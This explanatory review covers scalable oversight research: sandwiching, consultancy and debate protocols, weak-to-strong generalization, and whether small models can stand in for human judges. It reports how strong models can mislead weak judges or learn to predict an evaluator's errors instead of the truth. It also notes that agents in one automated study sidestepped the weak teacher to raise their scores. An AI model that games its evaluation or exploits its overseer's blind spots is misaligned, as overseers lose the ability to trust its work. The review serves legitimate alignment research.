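# Weak judges in scalable oversight experiments: what the weak-to-strong analogy shows, and what it assumes about the judge and its tools

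## What does the weak judge stand for in an oversight experiment?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check alone. The need for it comes from how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Once a model can produce fluent text, people rate samples of its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. Raters could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues,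 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not its answers are true.

To test an oversight method, experimenters need an overseer who lacks the ability to judge the answers unaided, but somebody has to know the right answers or the result can't be scored. With a system far beyond human ability, the first condition would be easy to meet and the second very hard. No such system existed in 2022, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) noted in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. So experimenters build a smaller version of the problem. They pick an overseer who is weak compared with a present-day model, and questions with a known correct answer, the ground truth.

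### Sandwiching

Such experiments usually follow a template called "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into a research design. The name refers to the model's ability at some task, which falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it needs. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts can do the task, and they supply the reference for scoring everyone else.

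Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also a lot of outdated research and internet rumour. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical books. Clinicians then grade the attempt. If it failed, the researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle. They want a method that works the first time, with no clinicians to catch the mistakes.

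Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. On the exam questions, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the model. The model's own best score was 66%.

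In each of that trial's two groups of five, one participant did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exams, 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results. The design depends on the overseer being weak enough, and the experimenters had to ensure this themselves by excluding people who could already do the task. That was defensible, since such people are not in the position the experiment represents. But, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledged, leaving out the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where the model's help adds nothing.

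Later experiments kept the sandwiching design but changed who filled the roles. Michael and colleagues wanted stronger arguers than the models of 2023, so people, mostly from New York University's debate team, played the powerful AI. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) kept the answer key but replaced the non-experts with weaker language models, to save money and run experiments faster. This left no people in the experiment, and the weak model became a stand-in judge, a model that represents a human overseer.

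### One question, three procedures

A protocol is a fixed procedure by which a judge, either a person or a model, uses stronger models to reach a verdict. An invented example shows how the main protocols differ. The judge is asked why a lighthouse keeper in a short story puts out the lamp on the last night, but has not read the story. Answer A is that he wants to keep a smuggler's boat out of the harbour. Answer B is that he has run out of oil. A is correct.

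Direct question answering is a baseline for what the judge can do without help. The judge sees the question and the two answers and picks one, which is close to random guessing when it doesn't have the story. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version where the judge gets the full text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call these two conditions the naive judge and the expert judge, and use them as rough lower and upper limits for the conditions in between.

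Consultancy adds one strong model, the consultant, which has read the story. A coin toss decides which answer it must defend. Suppose it gets B. The consultant writes that the keeper had complained about supplies all winter, and quotes a line about an oil can that "rang hollow". The judge may ask questions, such as whether there was any oil in the house the next morning, and the consultant replies as favourably to B as it can. After some rounds, the judge decides based on the consultant's case, chosen quotations and replies, without knowing whether the coin toss assigned the consultant the correct answer.

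Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of a single expert who may be misleading them. The coin toss makes that risk explicit. It also keeps the two answers equally likely in advance, so the score can be compared with a debate's. Experiments with model judges often skip the coin toss and run every question twice, with the consultant arguing a different side each time, then average the results.

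In debate, two copies of the strong model each argue for one answer. The debater for B opens with the hollow can. At the same time, without seeing B's speech, the debater for A opens with a passage in which the keeper counts four full cans behind the stairs. In the next round, A replies that the hollow can belongs to the previous winter, and B has to explain away the four full ones. The judge sees both cases, the quotations each side selected, and each side's attack on the other.

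The details vary between experiments. In Michael and colleagues' version, with human judges, each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and a consultant got double both allowances so that the judge read the same amount per round. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

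where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who finished at 80% on the right answer after three extra rounds scored about −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, and the small penalty stops the judge from dragging the debate out until the debaters have quoted the whole story. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability that the judge finally put on that debater's answer. Khan and colleagues, with model debaters, fixed the length at three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech for a debater and 300 for a consultant.

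These experiments build on *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by having them debate before a human judge and rewarding the winner. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of dispute to a point simple enough to settle, rather than compare every feature of both places. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

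Irving and colleagues also gave the idea a mathematical form, in which a fast algorithm H stands for the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, it can settle a question q only by computing H(q). If one debater, Alice, can give it evidence x, it can settle any question for which easily checked evidence exists, written ∃x H(q, x). If the other debater, Bob, can then reply with y, Alice wins only when her evidence holds up against every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀). When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. In theory, then, a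 very limited judge is enough. But the theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge that suits the problem, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy, leaving the behaviour of real people and models to experiment.

The procedures above assign answers at random, so one side must sometimes defend an answer it would have rejected. Two common variations remove this assignment. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does the same for debate. A proposer works out an answer and defends it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct. In the lighthouse example, a proposer that understood the story would answer A, and an honest critic would agree.

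The lighthouse judge is weak only because the experimenter withheld the story, which creates an information gap. Irving and colleagues openly chose this kind of handicap, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", because the models of 2018 were mostly weaker than people. In their first trial, the judge was a small image classifier that saw at most six pixels of a handwritten digit, while the debaters saw the whole digit. If the question were a hard algebra problem, there would instead be a capability gap, because the judge would see everything the debaters see but be worse at algebra. This is closer to what people would face with a system more capable than themselves.

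### Two kinds of weak-to-strong experiment

The words "weak" and "strong" also belong to a different experiment, which shares the motive but little of the procedure. In weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and colleagues train a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They then train a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered:

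(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (ceiling − weak model)

For example, if the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, or 0.6 of the gap. In practice, the strong models usually outscored their weak supervisors but rarely closed the whole gap.

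The lighthouse question shows how weak-to-strong generalization differs from debate. Suppose the weak model wrongly labels it B, and the strong model, after training on thousands of the weak model's labels, answers A. In weak-to-strong generalization that is a success, because the strong model has not copied its supervisor's error. In a debate, a judge who says B has failed, regardless of what the debaters know. Weak-to-strong generalization is meant to get good behaviour out of poor supervision, while debate is meant to improve the supervision. Burns and colleagues draw this distinction, but also note that their set-up resembles sandwiching and could be used to compare oversight methods. A weak model can also serve as a critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), it criticises the strong model's drafts instead of labelling or judging answers, on the view that useful criticism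 is often easier to give than a full verdict.

The two set-ups overlap when a judge's verdict is used as a training signal. Elasky and colleagues study debate as a way for a weak judge to produce more accurate rewards for a stronger model, and say that helping a human reader is not their main concern. A judge used for this purpose need not represent a person.

### A simulated person, or the overseer itself

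On one reading, a model judge simulates a human overseer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call their judges "stand-ins for human judges", and they list as limitations that the study involved no people and no AI anywhere near superhuman on many capabilities. Irving and colleagues suggested a more literal simulation. They expected human time to run short, so they proposed training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and then using it for most debates. Such a predictor can be checked by showing the same debate to the model and the person and comparing their verdicts. The 2024 judges were ordinary language models with a prompt, and nobody had fitted them to any person's judgments. They resemble a human overseer in being weaker than the debaters, but this doesn't show that they resemble one in other ways.

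Researchers have sometimes accepted models as stand-ins for human judges. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman said that trust in the whole approach comes from human supervision, but that a simulation of the judge could also be used where the highest reliability was not needed. On one slide, Bowman called model judges "likely a good proxy" for humans during training. This was a forecast, because the experiments with AI debaters on that slide had not yet used human judges.

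On the other reading, the model judge is the overseer that a laboratory would use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe using a previous-generation model to judge the next one during training as a natural way to develop models. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model giving the feedback.) The idea appeared earlier in the weak-to-strong work. Burns and colleagues listed as a practical advantage that success would help align GPT-4 with only GPT-3-level supervision, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the same point about GPT-4 supervising GPT-5.

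An experiment may use a substitute for the older model that would judge a newer one in the real arrangement. The 2026 judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model from the same generation as the model in training, which was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. One of Elasky and colleagues' pairings is closer to the real arrangement, with Claude Opus 4.5 judging its successor, Opus 4.6.

Many papers combine both readings. The 2026 study also presents its judge as analogous to a human, or a trusted proxy, who cannot evaluate a slightly superhuman model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) allow the judge to be "either a human or a weaker model", but they test and report the two separately because, as the title states, the two respond differently to debate.

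The problem with a judge that could nearly have answered the question alone depends on what the judge stands for. If it stands for a person facing a system far beyond human ability, the experiment has left out most of the difficulty, and a good score overstates how well the protocol works. If it stands for the overseer that a laboratory would really use, its ability is part of the arrangement under test, and weakening it would make the experiment less realistic. The concern is then whether the gap between this judge and this debater is anything like the gap between one generation of models and the next.

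## How far does the analogy between small models and people hold?

The explicit comparison between a small model and a human overseer comes from Burns and colleagues. In most earlier experiments with human supervisors, the models were no more capable than the people checking them, so the experiments did not include the central difficulty of supervising a more capable model. Burns and colleagues reintroduced it by using a small model in place of the person and a large one in place of a future system. They described this as removing one of the main differences between experiments and the real problem, and named two that remained, both of which probably make the results look better than they should.

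### The original experiment

The supervisors and students were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move, and the comparisons between replies used to train ChatGPT's reward model. A reward model predicts which of several replies people would prefer, and RLHF then trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Of these tasks, reward modelling is the closest to an overseer's work.

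Reward modelling was also the task on which the method did worst. Students that simply trained on the weak labels usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%. On the language datasets, they recovered more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

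A change to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, helped a great deal on the language datasets. Ordinary training penalises the student for departing from the weak label. The new objective mixes in a second penalty:

(1 − α) × (distance from the weak label) + α × (distance from the student's own firm answer)

The extra loss term trains the student toward its own current prediction, rounded to a definite yes or no, and α sets the term's weight relative to the supervisor's labels. A larger α reduces the penalty for contradicting the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding the term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between the models was small, the term helped little or did some harm.

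For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This added 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. They concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

All these percentages are shares of a gap, so the same percentage can represent a large or small gain in accuracy. The student in the earlier example recovered 0.6 of the gap by gaining 12 points. If the weak model scored 90% and the ceiling were 95%, a student at 93% would also recover 0.6, but by gaining only 3 points. A one-point error in measuring that student's accuracy would change the recovered share by 0.2, compared with 0.05 in the earlier example.

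Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reported a result much like the 93% student's. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers together with transcripts of debates between copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, then trained the larger model on the smaller ones' labels. On science questions this recovered 76.5% of the gap, raising accuracy from the supervisor's 90.0% to 92.6%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. They had ruled out the older and much smaller GPT-2 models as supervisors because, they said, these could not work closely with a strong model. That was a practical choice, but a supervisor 3.4 points below the ceiling is a poor stand-in for a person supervising a far more capable machine.

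### Errors that are easy to copy

A strong student can fail by learning what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. Suppose human raters often mistake confident writing for correct writing. A system that knows human habits well can learn this mistake from the labels and repeat it instead of using its own better knowledge. AI alignment theorists call such a system a human simulator.

Large models may find a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's, a disanalogy that Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. Their large models had read enormous amounts of human writing, but nobody had trained them to predict what a small language model would get wrong. If that made the small model's mistakes harder to copy, the experiment overstates how far a future system would outperform its human supervisors.

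The measurements are consistent with this worry but don't settle it. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying some errors. On reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This could be an encouraging sign about stronger models in general, or it could be peculiar to models learning from other models, in which case it would not carry over to human supervisors. Initial tests with other kinds of supervisor error gave some support to the second explanation, since students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

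*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every sufficiently capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting the truth. The theorem concerns idealised agents, so it does not show how soon a real model would do this. But the result depends on whether the mistakes are learnable, and Burns and colleagues suspect that small models and people differ in this respect. To get around the problem, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is, in the hope that the deployed model will respond as if to an ideal evaluator.

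A similar difference probably affects debates. A debater defending a false answer has to find an argument that its judge will accept. Language models' training data contains a great deal about what persuades people and much less about what persuades a given small model. Unless the debater was trained against the model judge, it may be worse at misleading that judge than a future system would be at misleading a person.

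### Answers that are already in the training text

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage, where the student's pretraining text already contains material similar to the test tasks. SciQ, one of the language datasets, consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the GPT-4 family's pretraining text included similar ones. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the things the student has already learned is wanted. A system more capable than people would have some knowledge that no human text contains, learned for instance by trial and error. Such knowledge may be harder to elicit, so this bias also makes the results look better than they should.

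One of their tests avoided leakage altogether. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for DINO, a stronger vision model that had learned from unlabelled images. In the 2024 version of the paper, Burns and colleagues report that DINO recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out categories that nobody had named to the student before. But these were human categories, plainly visible in the pictures, so the result may not extend to knowledge that people lack.

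Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of what pretraining contributes. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they repeated a weak-to-strong experiment at 154 saved stages of one model's pretraining and 317 stages of another's. The students had about 7 billion parameters and the supervisors about 1 billion. The task was to predict which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Students from early stages of pretraining did not outperform their supervisors. Students from later stages did, but their performance eventually levelled off and only fluctuated with further pretraining.

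Yao and colleagues also tested how well a simple linear classifier could detect the relevant concept in the student's internal activations. Weak supervision tended to work where the classifier did well, and in one setting the classifier's performance accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well weak supervision worked. It was a better predictor than the student's general skill at predicting text. This suggests that weak labels work when the student already represents the concept in a form that is easy to detect, at least for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two qualities they studied. They did not test mathematical reasoning or code.

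Theory partly supports this account. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved for two-layer networks that weak supervision can draw out knowledge from pretraining while leaving the model's other abilities intact. But students can surpass their teachers for other reasons. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on the student's greater capacity, stronger regularisation (constraints that stop a model from fitting every detail of its labels), or stopping training before the student learns the teacher's errors.

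If weak labels mainly point the student to a concept it already has, they might also point it to the wrong one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that labels a dataset without a supervisor by searching for the most coherent set of answers. In an extreme case, the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used more natural material in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When the task was to sort political statements by factual correctness, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets hide this weakness because nothing in them stands out more than truth does. The methods they tested used no weak supervisor, so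 the result is only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training, but the standard benchmarks may make both unsupervised elicitation and weak-to-strong training look easier than they are.

A method can also close nearly the whole gap between two small models and then do little for a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. The task was to predict which chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, while the agents recovered 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which says that the weak model "stands in for humans", reports that the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.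 But when the human researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it added half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the larger model's preferences was too crude, so the failure may be fixable.

The agents also sometimes left out the weak teacher. On mathematics, one agent had the student choose the most common answer to each problem. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers disqualified these entries, but one cannot tell from a high score for performance gap recovered alone whether the weak supervisor contributed anything.

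### Weaker in what respect?

It is tempting to place small models, people and large models on one scale of ability, with the overseer somewhere below the system it oversees. But two supervisors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this for a simple kind of learner, where

student's error = floor + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

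The floor is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The student inherits whatever part of the supervisor's error it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The theorem covers linear learners, and language models are far more complicated, but the example clearly shows that the supervisor's accuracy alone can't always predict the student's error.

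Something similar should hold for a judge, although a judge gives verdicts instead of training labels. Two judges may each answer 60% of questions correctly on their own. If one is bad at arithmetic and the other is easily impressed by quotations, the same debate can help one and mislead the other. So it matters whether small models are weak in the same ways people are.

The analogy holds only partly, because people and models can find different questions difficult. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared people and models on Japanese quiz questions. On one question, 67% of people correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often gave wrong answers such as "torch". People and models can also disagree about how much a mistake matters. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), both rated descriptions containing deliberate errors on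 a scale of 0 to 100. People rated descriptions with a wrong colour about 20 points lower than those with a wrong age, but GPT-4o's ratings showed no significant difference. In a debate, a mistake about a colour could therefore turn a human judge against a debater whom a model judge would still favour.

Other evidence supports the analogy. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models gave similar responses to everyday reasoning problems, down to individual items, and that changing a word or the framing could affect both. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that the two made similar kinds of error, but the order in which material was presented had a weaker and less consistent effect on the models. That difference could matter in a debate, where one side has to speak last. A model judge may therefore be a fair substitute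 for a human judge on only some questions, and the experimenter can't identify those questions from the model's overall accuracy.

A person may also tire of a long transcript or skim it. A model does not get bored, but a small one may have trouble using a long text. Lang and colleagues expected this of their weak models and averaged the predictions of four to compensate. A longer debate could therefore hurt both kinds of judge for different reasons, or hurt only one. People and models also differ in how they respond to rhetoric, since Carro and colleagues found that human and model judges responded differently to debate.

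Making a capable model act like a less capable person does not easily solve this. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested models that played students with a particular misconception. Feedback should help a real student most when it addresses the misconception. The simulated students responded almost the same way whether or not it did, and models able to solve the problem mostly switched to the right answer whatever the teacher said. A judge built this way could appear to learn a great deal from a debate when it had only stopped acting less capable than it is.

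Today's strong models may also be poor stand-ins for future ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges that its weak and strong models differed only in size, whereas future strong models may also differ in reasoning and planning. A person overseeing such a system might therefore face a skill gap that does not exist between the small and large models in today's experiments.

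### When the older model is the real judge

Many of the differences between small models and people matter less if the weak model is the actual overseer and not a stand-in for a person. A laboratory that trains a new model already has the previous one, which it has tested, released and watched in use. The older model reads faster than any person and costs far less per verdict. It is probably only somewhat weaker than its successor, so an experiment with a small capability gap is realistic. The judge should also make a model's errors, because the real overseer would be a model. Using models to examine models is plausible too, since Anthropic describes automated auditing tools, such as Petri, that measure failures like deception and sycophancy in AI models.

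This is a good defence of the judge's strength, but a weaker one of its independence. Newer models train on internet text that includes a lot of older models' writing, so a predecessor's mistakes may be quite easy for its successor to imitate, which would bring back the problem of imitation saliency. The two may also make the same mistakes without any imitation. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that errors were remarkably consistent across the language models it tested. If both models make the same mistake, the judge will approve the wrong answer, and nothing in the exchange will reveal the error.

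If model 3 judged model 4 and model 4 judges model 5, someone still has to establish that the first judge in the chain is reliable. Burns and colleagues tested a short chain of this kind, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which labelled examples for the next, through two intermediate sizes to the largest. In chess this worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. In preliminary tests on the language datasets it helped only a little, and on reward modelling it did not help.

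Even in chess, the first supervisor had trained on correct answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) also builds a chain in which each trained student becomes the next teacher. It uses a small set of examples with known labels to filter out labels that are probably wrong, so both chains depend on answers that somebody already knew to be right.

In practice, people would have to supply that start by checking the first judge on tasks they can do themselves. But the chain is meant to reach tasks people cannot do, and a judge's good record on the tasks they can check is imperfect evidence of how it will perform on the others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a theorem to this effect, which shows that an agent may learn to predict the evaluator instead of the truth even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make mistakes in other situations. The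 workable length of a chain also depends on how capable each judge is relative to the next model.

So an experiment with a previous-generation judge can show that one link in a chain of models holds, if the judge's verdicts deserve trust. The small model was originally meant to represent the problem of whether people can establish that trust, and a chain of models only moves the problem back to the first link.

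### Asking for criticism instead of a verdict

Another response is to ask less of the weak overseer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the overseer only comments on the strong model's draft, which the strong model then revises. The overseer may just point out that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking. People often do something similar when they use a model for a task they could not do themselves.

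On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the weak model solved 40% on its first attempt and the strong model solved 71.7%. With the weak model's criticism, the strong model reached 75%, a gain of two problems. With another pair of models, scores rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

The critic may account for less of the large gain on instructions than it seems, because the strong model also got a second try. The researchers took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same question. On instructions, with 16 attempts per question, the strong model produced at least one correct answer 88.0% of the time with these bad critiques, against 77.8% with no critiques. On the science questions, the bad critiques did not help (83.3% against 83.8%), while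 ordinary ones raised the figure to 90.4%. A test in which the strong model revised its answers without any critique would have separated the effect of the critique from that of the second try.

The researchers then trained the strong model to answer without critiques as it had answered with good ones. Its average score on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revised answer. The weak model no longer had to recognise a right answer, but selecting the critiques required an answer key, so someone still had to know the right answers.

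## How does the need for a gap decide which tasks are used?

A question is useful for testing debate if the judge often gets it wrong alone, the debaters usually get it right, and the experimenter has a known answer to score the verdict against. It is hard to meet all three conditions at once. If the judge already scores 95% alone, debate can add at most five points. Kenton and colleagues (2024) drew 128 questions from each of their datasets, and five points on 128 questions is about six verdicts, too few to tell a good protocol from a lucky one. If the debaters don't know the answer either, they have little to offer the judge.

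Khan and colleagues ran into both problems before they settled on reading comprehension. They first had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten public datasets, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The judge already scored above 70% alone, and on nine of the ten datasets debate did worse than asking a single model. They then tried GPQA, a set of very hard questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 scored below 40% on these, and the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case. They also paired GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, but it answered MMLU questions no better after reading the debates.

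A debater also has to be able to argue for the wrong answer. Developers train chat models to be honest, and debaters assigned to defend a false answer to an exam question often conceded. The judge then picks the right answer every time, but the debate has contributed nothing that would help when nobody knows which side is right.

Reading comprehension with a hidden text avoids most of these difficulties. The usual dataset, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. Its makers gave some people unlimited time to answer and others only 45 seconds with the text. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every unhurried reader and fewer than half of the hurried ones got it right, which selected questions that were hard without the text and clear with it. They used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their human judges were unlikely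 to have read. They also reduced the four options to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A long story usually contains a passage that seems to support the wrong answer, which the debater defending that answer can quote.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first trials found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), paid writers read a story and argued for one of two answers, in up to 500 characters with one to three short quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could consult the story, which was about 5,000 words long. Each worker rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. They did best with the quotations and no arguments, and worst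 with the story alone.

The debates may have failed to help because the writers on the two sides had not answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also selected the better half of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgement. The judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not significant. When a new scoring rule gave them more reason to abstain if unsure, they made mistakes at about the same rate either way (13.7% and 13.3%).

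In both trials the judge was short of time but could open the story. Reading the arguments may have used time that the judge could otherwise have used to read the passages around the quotations.

Michael and colleagues showed judges only the excerpts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. In 91% of their debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so the judges started out ignorant of the answer. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultancy is a weak baseline because about half the consultants were defending a false answer, but 84% is also well above the judges' starting point. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

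When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters used in those sessions, the judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the humans had, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was not yet a strong enough debater for the experiment.

Khan and colleagues got more out of models by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each speech and using the one that a second copy rated most persuasive. They tested both model judges and human judges, with these results:

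| Judge | Answering alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The human judges scored 60% on a separate batch of 24 questions and 88% on the 47 questions of the main test, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. The strongest model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the same model as the debaters, so it was weak only in that it had not read the story.

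These scores come from models that are now several generations old, so they don't indicate how well current models would argue or judge. But researchers have continued to use the design. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same hidden stories to train debaters. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returns to the image version of the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which the judge sees only the small sections of an image that the debaters reveal.

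### Passing on evidence or judging an argument

Khan and colleagues also ran one version in which the debaters could only quote the story, and another in which they could only argue. The model judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone. Arguments gave the debater defending the wrong answer more room to mislead. The researchers kept them in the main experiment because a debate with both is more natural for people to read, but 81% of the human judges said in a survey that they too relied mainly on the quotations. When a human judge picked the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause, found in 67% of cases, was that the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the single-turn trial, where quotations helped crowdworkers and arguments did not.

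A debate over a hidden text therefore works largely by getting the right passages to the judge. In the lighthouse example, the judge needs no special skill to see what four full cans of oil mean once somebody quotes the line. A judge facing a difficult proof already has every line in front of it and still can't tell whether the seventh follows from the sixth. Quoting lines won't settle that, and a good score on QuALITY is little reason to expect that a debate would.

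The judges in these debates had to weigh arguments to some extent. Michael and colleagues' judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though they saw only 61% as much quoted text. Having an opponent seems to have made each claim more informative, since a debater who misreads a passage can expect the other side to quote the next line. This requires the text to contain such a line, and Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the mistaken verdicts after debates, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. They also limit their result to debates in which a checker confirms that quotations are genuine, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story.

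### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that hiding the text from the judge is an artificial limit. A system far beyond human ability would differ from its overseers in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They therefore wanted tasks on which the judge was less able, not just less informed.

They used nine tasks, each with two possible answers. In three, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were MMLU, GPQA, school mathematics, artificial logic problems, questions designed to test truthfulness, and college-level questions with pictures. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The table compares how judges did after a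 debate with how they did when answering directly, without the article if there was one. It leaves out the picture task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge and where debate made no significant difference.

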